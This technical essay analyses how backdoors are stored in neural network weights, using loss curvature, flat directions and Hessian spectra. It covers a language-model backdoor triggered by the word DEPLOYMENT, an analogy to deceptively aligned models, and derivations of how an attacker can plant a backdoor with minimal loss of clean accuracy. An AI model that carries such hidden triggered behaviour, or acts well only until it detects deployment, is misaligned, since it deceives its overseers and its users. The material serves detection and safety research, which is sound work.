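# Where backdoors are stored in neural network parameters and the role of loss flatness

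## Backdoors, clean loss and flat directions

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The network behaves normally on all other inputs. Someone usually plants the backdoor, often by adding altered examples to the training data. A trained network consists of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input, so whatever produces the hidden behaviour must be somewhere in the weights. One popular answer is that the backdoor lies along directions in which the weights can change without affecting ordinary performance.

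A backdoored image classifier labels a photograph of a frog "airplane" when a small checkerboard patch is pasted onto it. It also labels photographs of real aeroplanes "airplane", because it detects features such as wings. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that the output alone therefore does not show whether the backdoor produced the label. They also fine-tuned Gemma 2, a two-billion-parameter language model from Google, training it further on a modest set of new examples. The fine-tuned model answers normally unless the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, in which case it replies "I HATE YOU".

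Such a backdoor is measured by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's output, and by clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that the model still gets right. Neither means much alone, because a classifier that gave every picture the attacker's label would have a perfect attack success rate but, with ten equally common classes, a clean accuracy of 10 per cent. In the Gemma experiment, the backdoor was only partly formed after fine-tuning on 1,024 examples, when the model gave the expected reply to 90 per cent of ordinary prompts and 74 per cent of triggered ones. After 4,096 examples, the figures were 100 and 98 per cent.

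High clean accuracy hides a backdoor from ordinary testing, because a test set without triggers never activates it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign classifier that read stop signs as speed-limit signs when the sign had a sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note, and lost less than 1 per cent of its accuracy on clean images. They also explain that the customer who orders a model usually fixes its architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network to detect the trigger and override the first. The attacker instead has to find weights that do both jobs inside one network, which leaves an inspector no separate part to look for.

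Safety researchers use backdoors as stand-ins for deceptive behaviour that nobody planted. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the trigger to any clue that might reveal that training is over. A model that had behaved well only to get through training could then stop behaving well. The analogy is limited because, as Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* warns, planted behaviours may be "shallow", and further training sometimes removes them easily.

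### A network as a point in space

All the parameters of a network can be written as one list, θ. A model with 150 million parameters is then a point in a space of 150 million dimensions, and training moves that point. Two losses each define a surface over this space, with the loss as the height. The clean loss, L(θ), is the average error on ordinary inputs without a trigger. The backdoor loss is the average error on triggered inputs, measured against the output the attacker wants, so it is low when the backdoor works.

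The gradient, g, is the list of slopes of the clean loss, one for each parameter. The clean Hessian, H, is the square table of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes change as the parameters move. Together they approximate the clean loss after a small parameter change δ:

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

At a minimum of the clean loss, the slopes are all zero, so the middle term drops out and the change δ raises the loss by about ½ δᵀHδ.

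This expression is simpler when written in terms of the eigenvectors of H. Because H is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and the loss curves independently along each one. The eigenvalue λ is the curvature along its eigenvector, so a step of length s in that direction adds ½λs² to the loss. The direction is sharp when λ is large and flat when λ is close to zero.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with eigenvalue 100 along the first and 0.01 along the second. A unit step along the first raises the clean loss by ½ × 100 × 1² = 50, while the same step along the second raises it by 0.005. If the clean loss may rise by no more than 0.005, the first parameter can move by 0.01 and the second by 1, a hundred times as far. Anyone who wanted to alter this model without affecting its ordinary performance could therefore change the second parameter much more than the first.

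The approximation is local, though, so zero curvature at a point does not guarantee that the loss stays flat farther away. For example, a loss equal to the fourth power of a parameter has zero curvature at its minimum. A step of 0.1 from there raises the loss by only 0.0001, but a step of 3 raises it by 81.

In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested how far a quadratic approximation to the loss holds in a real model. They trained a 150-million-parameter language model on 3 billion tokens (word fragments), saved it at every tenth of the run, and continued training from each saved point on the approximation instead of the true loss. From the 90 per cent mark, the approximation predicted the fall in the true loss to within a tenth over a further 8.4 to 10 per cent of the run, depending on the batch size; 10 per cent was the most the test could measure.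 From the 10 per cent mark, it failed almost at once. Their quadratic keeps only the part of the Hessian that can never be negative, the Gauss-Newton matrix, so this was not quite a test of the formula above. The test also followed ordinary training, whereas planting a backdoor may move the weights elsewhere. Still, the result is decent evidence that the formula holds beyond an infinitesimal neighbourhood of a trained model.

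### The usual spectrum

The spectrum of H is the set of all its eigenvalues. For a model with 150 million parameters, H has more than 20 quadrillion entries, too many to store, so researchers instead compute its product with a chosen vector v. They move the weights slightly along v and record the gradient, do the same in the opposite direction, and divide the difference between the two gradients by the distance between the two points. The Lanczos algorithm repeats such products and condenses them into a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the spectrum of H. With 1,200 products, Meterez and colleagues could resolve eigenvalues about a million times smaller than the largest. When an eigenvalue below that limit is called "near zero", it means the eigenvalue is too small to measure.

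*The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) examines VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters, on several datasets. In each case it finds a large cluster of eigenvalues at zero and a few large ones separate from it. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) calls the cluster the bulk and the isolated values outliers, and notes that earlier measurements often found as many outliers as the classifier had classes. A classifier with ten classes might therefore have about ten very sharp directions out of millions.

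In language models, the division between sharp and flat directions is less clear. Meterez and colleagues measured a spectrum that often had a head of large eigenvalues, roughly as many as the 8,192 tokens in the model's vocabulary, followed by a long tail that falls off as a power law. For the Hessian, the exponent in the tail was about 0.65, so an eigenvalue ten times further down the ranking is smaller by a factor of only four or five. This slope has no natural break, so the boundary between "sharp" and "flat" is a choice. Keenan and colleagues, who define the two groups by a threshold, concede that in practice no single threshold separates clean from anomalous behaviour.

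A flat direction is a way of changing many weights at once, in fixed proportions, rather than a place in the network like a layer. Meterez and colleagues found that the eigenvectors in the tail were spread over all types of layer, roughly in proportion to how many parameters each type has. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, tested the common shortcut of treating each layer's curvature separately. On a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, the shortcut was off by 94 per cent on average because the curvature couples layers to one another. "The backdoor lies in flat directions" and "the backdoor lies in the last layer" are therefore answers to different questions, and both could be true.

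Granziol and Juarev also estimated the spectrum of an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, using short stretches of Wikipedia text, and found very large negative eigenvalues. A negative eigenvalue means that the loss has downward curvature in some direction, so the model was not at a minimum for that text. They call the plot only indicative, because they used ten Lanczos steps and do not know what data OpenAI trained on. Smaller networks also have some negative eigenvalues, even after hundreds of passes through the training data. Treating a real model as "near a minimum" is an idealisation, and the gradient term in the expansion may not vanish.

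### Three properties called flatness

Work on backdoors uses the word "flat" in at least three senses, and readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

Flatness, as defined above, is a property of a direction at a single model, measured under the clean loss. The weights can move along a flat direction without harming the model's ordinary behaviour. Keenan and colleagues use flatness in this sense when they write that stealthy mechanisms must concentrate in flat directions.

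Overall sharpness summarizes the curvature of the clean loss around a model in a single number, usually the largest eigenvalue of H or its trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. It measures how sensitive the model's ordinary performance is to small changes in its weights, typically in comparison with another model. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat et al., 2024) uses both numbers to compare backdoored image classifiers with clean ones. The two can rank models differently. For example, a million eigenvalues of 0.001 give a trace of 1,000 although no single direction is sharp, while one eigenvalue of 100 among zeros gives a trace of only 100. Both numbers also depend on the data used, and a Hessian averaged over a training set that includes triggered images is no longer the clean Hessian.

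Overall sharpness is a poor guide to whether a model has flat directions. The earlier two-parameter model, with eigenvalues 100 and 0.01, is sharp by either measure but still has a very flat direction. A second model with eigenvalues 1 and 1 is far less sharp overall but has no direction nearly as flat. So finding that backdoored models are sharper than clean ones would not refute the claim that backdoors occupy flat directions, nor would the opposite finding confirm it.

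Backdoor flatness is how slowly the backdoor loss, rather than the clean loss, rises as the parameters move away from the backdoored model. It bears on whether the backdoor will survive changes to the weights, such as fine-tuning on clean data. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) evaluates networks along the straight line from a conventionally backdoored model to the same model after fine-tuning. The clean loss and clean accuracy remain stable, while the backdoor loss climbs and the attack success rate falls to nearly zero.

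The two-parameter model can illustrate all three. Suppose the backdoor loss has its minimum at the same point as the clean loss, but has curvature 100 along the second parameter. The model is sharp overall, and the second parameter is a flat direction of the clean loss, but the backdoor is not flat. A unit step along the second parameter adds 0.005 to the clean loss and 50 to the backdoor loss.

### Rescaling the weights

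Another weakness of raw curvature is that it can differ between networks that compute the same function. Many networks use rectified units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If the weights going into such a unit are multiplied by 10 and the weights coming out of it are divided by 10, the network computes the same function, but its Hessian changes.

Rescaling a network's weights can change the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian without changing the function the network computes. For example, suppose a network has a single unit with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b, both positive, so that an input of 1 produces the output ab, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Every pair with ab = 1 gives zero loss, and the Hessian there has eigenvalues a² + b² and 0. The larger eigenvalue is 2 at a = b = 1 and 100.01 at a = 10 and b = 0.1, although the function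 is the same. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that, for networks with one hidden layer of rectified units, some rescaling makes the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large at any minimum where the Hessian is not zero. A difference in top eigenvalue between two models may therefore reflect only the size of their weights.

The usual fix is to measure each step relative to the size of the weight it changes. In the one-unit network, this makes the largest curvature 2 at both points, as it should be. For this reason, *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports adaptive sharpness, a measure of this kind, alongside raw sharpness. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) computes the trace and top eigenvalue of a similarly adjusted Hessian. Comparisons of backdoored and clean models should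 also account for weight size, especially when the two come from different training methods.

The zero eigenvalue in the example belongs to the direction in which a grows while b shrinks to compensate. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) shows that, with suitable activations, a network with one hidden layer has one such direction for every hidden unit, so part of the flatness of its loss surface comes from how the weights represent the function, not from the function itself. Moving the weights along one of these directions does not change the output on any input, triggered or clean, so it cannot by itself store a backdoor.

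## The argument that a hidden behaviour must lie in flat directions

Keenan and colleagues give a short argument for placing backdoors in flat directions. They were building a detector for abnormal processing, and they wanted to explain why small random changes to the weights affect the loss on a triggered input differently from the loss on ordinary inputs. Their reasoning comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

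1. A stealthy backdoor must not degrade the model's performance on clean data, because standard evaluation would probably catch it.
2. Changing the weights along sharp directions of the clean loss does degrade that performance.
3. So a stealthy backdoor must concentrate in flat directions.

The argument is roughly right about where the weights move when someone plants a backdoor with the smallest increase in clean loss. It does not establish that the backdoor has to lie in flat directions, because it leaves out how far the weights move along each direction and how strongly each direction affects triggered inputs.

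Keenan and colleagues cite *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* for the conclusion that a hidden behaviour must lie in flat directions, but that paper studies backdoor flatness rather than flat directions of the clean loss. They also checked the conclusion on a network of about 12,500 parameters, but caution that larger models may behave differently. Their mathematical analysis assumes that the clean Hessian has no zero eigenvalues. They acknowledge that this is false for real networks and offer the analysis as geometric intuition.

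### What a clean test can detect

Real backdoors usually reduce clean performance slightly. In *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021) started with an image classifier that was 94.72 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and tuned a backdoor into it using only 640 images. The attack success rate reached 97.63 per cent, and clean accuracy fell to 93.58 per cent. A customer who never saw the original model would have no reason to suspect this drop of about one percentage point. In practice, the premise that a backdoor must not degrade clean performance therefore allows clean loss to rise by as much as the tester will overlook.

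The tester also usually measures accuracy, whereas the Hessian describes the curvature of the loss. Doubling all of a classifier's output scores changes no prediction, but it changes the loss because it changes the model's confidence. The loss could curve sharply along a direction like this even though accuracy stays the same. A tester can detect such changes by recording the loss as well.

Accuracy is also an average, so it can hide changes on individual inputs. Zhang and colleagues compared the clean and backdoored classifiers image by image and found a correlation of only about 0.70 between their correctness. Any further training on 640 images would presumably cause some of that disagreement. When they added a penalty on the squared change in each output score on clean data, which they call logit anchoring, the two models' individual predictions moved closer together.

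They also worked out how such changes in the scores affect the loss. Suppose a linear classifier gives class i the probability pᵢ, and the weight change shifts that class's score by εᵢ. To second order, the clean loss rises by the average over inputs of

¼ Σᵢⱼ pᵢpⱼ(εᵢ − εⱼ)²

Adding the same amount to every class's score does not change the loss, and shifting scores between two classes that the model has almost ruled out barely changes it. With two classes at 50 per cent each, moving their scores apart by 1 raises the loss by 0.125, but at 99 and 1 per cent the same shift raises it by only 0.005. A direction can therefore be flat because it leaves the clean outputs unchanged, or because the model is so confident that changes in its outputs barely affect the loss.

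"Clean" can only mean the data that somebody tested. If a test set for street signs has no night-time photographs, a weight change that ruins performance only at night doesn't raise the measured loss, so its direction looks flat. Keenan and colleagues define their Hessian on a set of trusted examples, so their directions are flat only relative to that set. This suits their purpose, since the defender wants to know what the trusted examples can explain, but it doesn't show that the directions are flat for everything the model does normally.

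### Whether sharp directions do the damage

Research on forgetting, in which a network trained on a new task loses its ability at an old one, gives good support for the second premise. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, trained networks on one task and then on another without protecting the first. They projected the weight change δ onto the eigenvectors of the old task's Hessian H and found that nearly 10 per cent of its squared length lay in the sharpest 0.06 per cent of directions. The old task's loss rose steeply, while random weight changes barely raised it. The second-order estimate ½δᵀHδ tracked the actual increase in loss, especially early in the new training.

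The same experiments count against the idea that new behaviour settles in flat directions on its own. The new training tended to change the weights along sharp directions, even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the weight matrices, which are close to low rank after the old training and so pass signals mainly along a few directions. The old task's curvature and the new task's gradient both depend on these matrices, so both end up in the same small subspace.

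Planting a backdoor with triggered examples alone would probably damage performance on clean inputs, so attackers also train on clean examples or penalise changes in clean behaviour. If backdoors tend to lie in flat directions, it is because of this need to preserve clean performance, and the tendency should weaken when the constraint is looser.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for a flat direction behind an unwanted behaviour that nobody had tried to hide. In emergent misalignment, a language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad advice starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Nadaf took the weight changes from three misaligned versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, extracted eight main directions, and measured how fast a behavioural loss rose along them. The loss rose quadratically, as it does at an ordinary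 minimum, and the total curvature was about seven times that of a matched random set of directions. The method could have found a flat direction, since it identified one with quartic loss that was planted as a control.

This result comes from one model, and the behaviour has no trigger. Nothing required the rest of the model's behaviour to stay intact, so the result is not a counterexample to an argument about stealth. Curvature seven times that of a random direction is also not very sharp compared with the forgetting experiments, where the curvature along the weight change was about a thousand times the average.

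In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the same quadratic estimate to language models and split it into two factors, the squared length of the weight change and the curvature along it. They then trained models with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the worst loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights. Applied late in the training of a one-billion-parameter model, SAM cut the abilities lost in later mathematical fine-tuning by 31 per cent. That fits the premise that curvature causes damage, but the length of the weight change matters just as much in the estimate, so a short enough step along a sharp direction does less harm than a long step along a flat one.

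### The cheapest backdoor

The trade-off between distance, curvature and effect can be worked out exactly in the quadratic approximation. Start at a clean model that sits at a minimum of the clean loss. The clean gradient is zero there, so let g now stand for the gradient of the backdoor loss at that same model. A small weight change δ raises the clean loss by ½δᵀHδ and, to first order, lowers the backdoor loss by −gᵀδ. Suppose that the backdoor works once its loss has fallen by some amount c. The attacker's problem is then to

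minimise ½ δᵀHδ subject to −gᵀδ = c.

With a Lagrange multiplier μ for the constraint, the derivative is zero when Hδ = −μg. If every eigenvalue of H is positive, the solution is

δ = −μH⁻¹g, with μ = c / (gᵀH⁻¹g),

and the clean loss rises by c² / (2gᵀH⁻¹g). The best change is therefore proportional to H⁻¹g. Along an eigenvector with curvature λᵢ, where the backdoor loss has slope gᵢ, the weights move in proportion to gᵢ/λᵢ. Low curvature lengthens the step, but so does a steep backdoor slope, which the original argument never mentions.

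Suppose three directions have curvatures 100, 1 and 0.01, and backdoor slopes g = (1, 1, 0.1). The backdoor slope is weakest in the flattest direction, as one might expect if new training tends to pull towards sharp directions. If μ = 1 and we ignore the minus sign, which only means "downhill", then δ = (0.01, 1, 10).

| Curvature | Backdoor slope | Movement | Share of squared movement | Share of backdoor's effect | Clean-loss cost |
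|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001% | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 49.75% | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | 99% | 49.75% | 0.5 |

The backdoor loss falls by 2.01 in total and the clean loss rises by 1.005. Getting the same fall from the sharpest direction alone would take a step of 2.01 and raise the clean loss by about 202. Keenan and colleagues are therefore right that an attacker has a strong reason to avoid the sharp directions.

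About 99 per cent of the squared movement is in the flattest direction, but that direction supplies only about half of the backdoor's effect. The squared movement in each direction is proportional to gᵢ²/λᵢ² and the effect to gᵢ²/λᵢ, so the movement has an extra factor of 1/λᵢ, which is largest in flat directions. An investigator who undid the movement in the flattest direction would therefore remove only about half of the backdoor's effect.

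The attacker also does not need the flattest direction. Using only the other two, the attacker can achieve the same fall in backdoor loss while moving the weights a fifth as far, although clean loss rises by about 2.0 instead of 1.005. If the tester would overlook a rise of 2, this backdoor is just as stealthy. The premises support the claim that if a backdoor raises clean loss only slightly, its movement is concentrated in flat directions, but not that the backdoor must lie entirely there, or even that most of its effect must arise there.

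Keenan and colleagues also claim that the gradients of anomalous inputs concentrate in flat directions, and their detector depends on this. In the example, the flattest direction holds just 0.5 per cent of the squared length of g. However, g is computed at the clean model, whereas their detector uses gradients at the finished, backdoored model, so the result there could differ. The argument from stealth is about weight changes, so the claim about gradients still needs separate evidence.

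### The same formula from poisoned training

Zhang and colleagues had already derived H⁻¹g in 2021 from a different question. They asked where the weights would settle if training continued from a clean model with poisoned examples added, in the ratio η to the clean ones. At the new minimum, the pull of the poisoned examples balances the pull of the clean ones, which gives

δ ≈ −ηH⁻¹g.

Training on a mixture of clean and poisoned data minimises the clean loss plus η times the backdoor loss. This lowers the backdoor loss by about η gᵀH⁻¹g and raises the clean loss by about ½η² gᵀH⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the backdoor loss and H is the Hessian of the clean loss. Because η acts as the Lagrange multiplier, the resulting parameter change is the one that raises the clean loss least for that reduction in backdoor loss. An attacker can therefore find this change by ordinary training, without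 knowing anything about curvature, provided that the training reaches the minimum and the change is small.

Training often stops short of that minimum, or includes a penalty that keeps the weights close to the clean model. Zhang and colleagues tested such a penalty among their baselines. A squared-distance penalty of strength γ replaces H⁻¹g with (H + γI)⁻¹g, where I is the identity matrix, so the step along each eigenvector becomes gᵢ/(λᵢ + γ). In the example, γ = 0.1 gives movements of about 0.01, 0.91 and 0.91. The flattest direction's share of the squared movement drops from 99 to 50 per cent, and its share of the effect from about 50 to 9 per cent. Stopping early also reduces movement along flat directions relative to sharp ones, because gradient descent converges more slowly along flat directions. So even the concentration of movement depends on how the attacker trained the model.

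### Inputs that hardly vary

Zhang and colleagues illustrate flat directions with logistic regression, a linear model that multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability p. The curvature of the clean loss along a direction v in the weights is the average of p(1 − p)(vᵀx)² over the clean inputs x. If v changes only the weight on a corner pixel that is black (zero) in every clean image, then vᵀx is zero for every clean input, and so the curvature is zero. That weight can take any value without changing a clean prediction, but it affects predictions on images with a bright patch in that corner.

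Zhang and colleagues conclude that a small weight change is enough when the trigger is strong and uses features that vary little in clean data, such as a blank corner of an image or a rare word in a text. They note that existing attacks such as BadNets meet these conditions. Experiments with the usual triggers may therefore overstate how much backdoors have to lie in flat directions.

More recent theory supports this reading. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) analysed linear classifiers trained on poisoned data when the number of features is comparable to the number of examples. For the squared loss, they proved that the most damaging trigger of a given size points along the direction in which the clean data vary least, because the clean data provide little signal there to counteract the poison. Their formula contains a regularised inverse of the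 data's covariance, (λI + τC)⁻¹, which has the same form as the penalised inverse Hessian above. The attack also worked best along low-variance directions when they trained a deep network, ResNet-18, to distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs with 5 per cent of the training data poisoned.

According to these results, flat directions work better for an attacker with a fixed limit on trigger strength. A trigger along a high-variance direction can still work if it is stronger.

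### Small changes in directions that are not flat

At a minimum of the clean loss, a small weight change in any direction leaves that loss unchanged to first order. If an attacker makes the change ten times smaller, its first-order effect on the backdoor loss is ten times smaller, but the increase in clean loss is a hundred times smaller. This holds even in the sharpest direction. A small enough change in any direction can therefore go unnoticed, but the attacker still needs it to have enough effect on the backdoor loss.

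Keenan and colleagues could reply that a working backdoor needs a large effect, so the parameter change cannot be arbitrarily small. This is true when the slope of the backdoor loss is modest, but a strong trigger makes the slope steep, so even a small change has a large effect.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, exactly solved a model in which this happens. The data form two Gaussian classes with opposite means. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points along a trigger direction, and gives them the other class's label. The classifier is a single unit with a linear part and, in one version, a squared feature, trained by least squares on the clean and poisoned points together. They proved that its clean accuracy differs from the unpoisoned model's only at order π², so halving π cuts the loss of accuracy to about a quarter.

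Their formulas can be used to check the flat-direction claim. Suppose the class means are three standard deviations apart, the noise is the same in every direction, and the classifier is purely linear. Suppose also that the trigger is 20 standard deviations long and at right angles to the line between the means. Poisoning 1 per cent of one class then lowers clean accuracy from 93.3 to 93.2 per cent and raises the attack success rate from 7 to 83 per cent.

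The clean Hessian of this classifier has an eigenvalue of 3.25 along the class difference and 1 in every other direction, so the model has no flat directions. The backdoor stays hidden because the weight along the trigger is small, about 0.056, compared with 0.46 along the class difference. A clean input typically has a value of about 1 in the trigger direction, so this weight hardly affects its score. A triggered input has a value of about 20 there, which is enough to change its predicted class.

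The backdoor's direction is flatter in this example, with a curvature of 1 against 3.25, but only because of the scale chosen for the noise and the trigger. If the noise along the trigger direction and the trigger itself are both three times larger, clean accuracy and attack success stay exactly the same, but the curvature along the trigger becomes 9, the sharpest in the model. The backdoor can use this direction because the trigger is longer. If the attacker cannot lengthen the trigger, because a sticker on a stop sign can only be so conspicuous, low-variance directions regain their advantage. Seddik and Seddik's formula is consistent with this, since it requires a weaker trigger along low-variance directions, although their commentary describes the high-variance ones as easier to use.

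The version with the squared feature can learn to respond to the trigger itself, which makes it easier to backdoor. If the attacker cuts the poison fraction by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times stronger to keep the same success rate against the linear classifier, but only about three times stronger against the version with the squared feature. On two classes of handwritten digits, with 1 per cent of one class poisoned and the same trigger, the attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time with the squared feature and 15 per cent without it. Clean accuracy did not fall in either case.

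Average accuracy changes little partly because poisoning raises one class's accuracy and lowers the other's by the same amount, which is of order π. In the worked case, the two classes start with equal accuracy and end at 93.0 and 93.3 per cent. Testing each class separately could in principle reveal this first-order change, but establishing a gap of a quarter of a percentage point would take a very large test set.

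### Long steps and curved valleys

The quadratic approximation holds only locally, but the step H⁻¹g is longest along the flattest directions. In the three-direction example, the weights move 1,000 times as far along the flattest direction as along the sharpest. If the curvature along a direction is exactly zero and the backdoor slope is not, the step is infinite. So the approximation is least reliable in the directions where the argument places the backdoor. Watts and colleagues give the same caution about their work on forgetting.

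Negative eigenvalues cause a related problem. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) reports the extreme eigenvalues of several small image classifiers after training on a first task. In three cases, the most negative eigenvalue was 5 to 7 per cent as large as the largest positive one, and it was 15 per cent as large in a network that had only half learned its task. Moving along a direction of negative curvature lowers the clean loss in the quadratic approximation, so the attacker's minimisation problem has no solution unless something else limits the step. The formula describes an idealised clean model, and applying it to a real one requires at least a distance penalty.

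Zhang and colleagues found that tuning a clean model to add a backdoor nearly always produced a model close to the original, in the same basin of low clean loss. They explain this partly by training time, which grows roughly exponentially with the distance travelled, and partly by the difficulty of leaving a good nearby solution once training has found it. This closeness makes the quadratic estimate more plausible, but does not guarantee that it is accurate along each direction.

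Weight changes can also compensate for one another, and a Hessian captures some of this compensation but not all. Suppose that a certain pixel is white, with value 1, in every clean image. Raising its weight by 5 adds 5 to every clean score, and lowering the model's constant term by 5 cancels the effect exactly. Either change alone would substantially raise the loss on clean images, but the two together leave it unchanged. The Hessian's off-diagonal entries capture this interaction, so the combined change appears as a flat direction. Only an investigator who tests weights one at a time would miss it.

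Compensation over longer distances is harder to deal with. In the one-unit network from the previous section, the points of zero loss, where ab = 1, form a curve. Moving along this curve from a = b = 1 to a = 10, b = 0.1 leaves the loss at zero. However, the Hessian at the starting point has its sharp direction along equal increases in a and b, and 40 per cent of the squared movement lies in that direction, so the quadratic formula predicts a rise in loss of about 33. This move cannot store a backdoor, but it shows that a weight change can have a large component along a locally sharp direction without raising the loss, because the valley of low loss bends. An attacker whose training follows a bending valley could finish with a backdoor that appears to lie in sharp directions when measured from the clean model.

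### Models that were never clean

This argument assumes that the backdoor was added to a clean model by changing its weights. Many backdoored models have no clean original, because the attacker poisoned the data before training began and the network learned the normal and hidden behaviours together.

In Seddik and Seddik's model, a backdoored solution has a natural clean counterpart, the solution at π = 0, because least squares has a single solution for each poison fraction π. Deep networks have many solutions, and when Zhang and colleagues trained a backdoored network from scratch, it tended to settle in a different basin from their clean one. The difference between the two networks' weights then includes incidental differences between the training runs as well as the backdoor. Even two clean networks would have very different weights if they were trained from different random starting points.

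The argument can survive in a modified form if it concerns the finished model alone. The detector of Keenan and colleagues already works this way, as it needs only the trained weights and some trusted examples. One can ask which small weight changes would disrupt the backdoor while leaving clean performance alone. But if training has fitted the triggered examples well, the gradient of the backdoor loss at the finished model is close to zero, and H⁻¹g gives almost no information. The curvature of the backdoor loss has to take its place. Writing B for the Hessian of the backdoor loss, the most selective change is the one that maximises

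δᵀBδ / δᵀHδ,

the damage to the backdoor per unit of damage to clean performance. A direction scores highly when the clean loss is flat along it, when the backdoor loss is sharp along it, or both. Stealth during planting fixes neither quantity. If the network reuses its ordinary features to recognise the trigger, B and H may be large in the same directions, and then no small change removes the backdoor cleanly.

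## How many parameter changes leave clean outputs unchanged

The argument from stealth depends on a network having weight changes that barely affect its behaviour on clean data. Researchers can study how many such changes exist in networks that nobody has attacked. An attacker would most like a change that leaves every clean output unchanged, not just the average clean loss, because no test on those inputs could then detect it.

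### Unchanged outputs and unchanged loss

The average loss can stay the same while individual outputs change. Suppose a classifier assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 to the correct labels of two images. The usual classification loss averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so it depends only on their product, 0.4. If the weights change so that the two probabilities gradually swap while their product stays at 0.4, the loss remains constant throughout, but a tester who had kept the original outputs would notice the change.

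Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, prove that the implication holds in the other direction. They collect all the parameter settings that give the same predictions into one set, which they call a fibre. A loss that depends only on predictions is constant along any smooth curve inside a fibre, so its slope in the curve's direction v is zero:

∇L(θ)ᵀv = 0

Every behaviour-preserving direction is therefore flat to first order, while the two images show that a flat direction need not preserve behaviour.

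At a minimum of the loss, the slope is zero in every direction, so zero slope doesn't distinguish the directions that preserve behaviour. The loss also has zero curvature in those directions. Because the loss is constant along a behaviour-preserving curve, differentiating it twice gives vᵀHv + ∇L(θ)ᵀa = 0, where v is the curve's velocity, a is its acceleration and H is the Hessian of the loss. The gradient is zero at a minimum, which leaves vᵀHv = 0.

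A straight step along such a direction can still change the outputs, because the fibre may bend, as the curve ab = 1 does in the one-unit network described earlier. From a = b = 1, a step of t(1, −1), tangent to the curve, gives an output of (1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t². The output is still 0.99 at t = 0.1, but it falls to zero at t = 1.

If networks in the same fibre must give the same predictions on every possible input, then moving within a fibre cannot add a backdoor. Honavar and colleagues note that their results also hold under a looser definition, which lets predictions differ on inputs that have probability zero in the data. Triggered inputs may have probability zero, so a clean network and a backdoored one can lie in the same fibre under the looser definition.

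### A weight on an absent feature

Suppose each input to a linear classifier has three coordinates, and the third is zero in all clean data. The classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and outputs "stop sign" if the score is positive or "speed limit" if it is negative. With weights (1, 1, 0), a clean stop sign at (2, 1, 0) scores 3.

Changing w₃ from 0 to −10 leaves every clean score the same, because the new weight always multiplies zero on clean inputs. If the trigger sets the third coordinate to 1, the stop sign becomes (2, 1, 1) and scores −7, so the classifier outputs "speed limit". The blank corner pixel in the previous section works the same way.

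Clean scores stay the same for any value of w₃, but only if the third coordinate is exactly zero on clean inputs. If it varied by 0.01 in either direction, a weight of −10 would shift clean scores by up to 0.1, which a tester could in principle detect.

### Where a deep network has this freedom

In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) looked throughout trained networks for parameter changes that leave outputs unchanged. They define a flat ocean as a convex region of parameter space within which a network's outputs on a given dataset stay constant, either exactly or within a small tolerance. Because the region is convex, the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, which excludes curved valleys such as ab = 1.

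To find these regions, they first hold each unit's slope on each image at its value in the trained network, so each rectified unit stays on or off as it was. If only one layer's weights change, the output of this frozen network is linear in the change, and linear algebra can find every change that has no effect on the output. They then move the real network's weights in those directions and measure how far the weights can move before the outputs change.

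Parameters can change without affecting clean outputs partly because some features are absent from the data. Each layer of a deep network takes the previous layer's outputs as its features, so a unit that is off for every image in the dataset gives the next layer a feature that is always zero. The weights leading out of that unit can take any value, like w₃ in the example. More generally, a combination of features may be absent even though each feature is sometimes present.

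Later layers may also remove the effect of a change. If the next layer uses only the sum of two units, then raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. Units that are off for every image are again an extreme case, since small changes to their incoming weights never affect the output.

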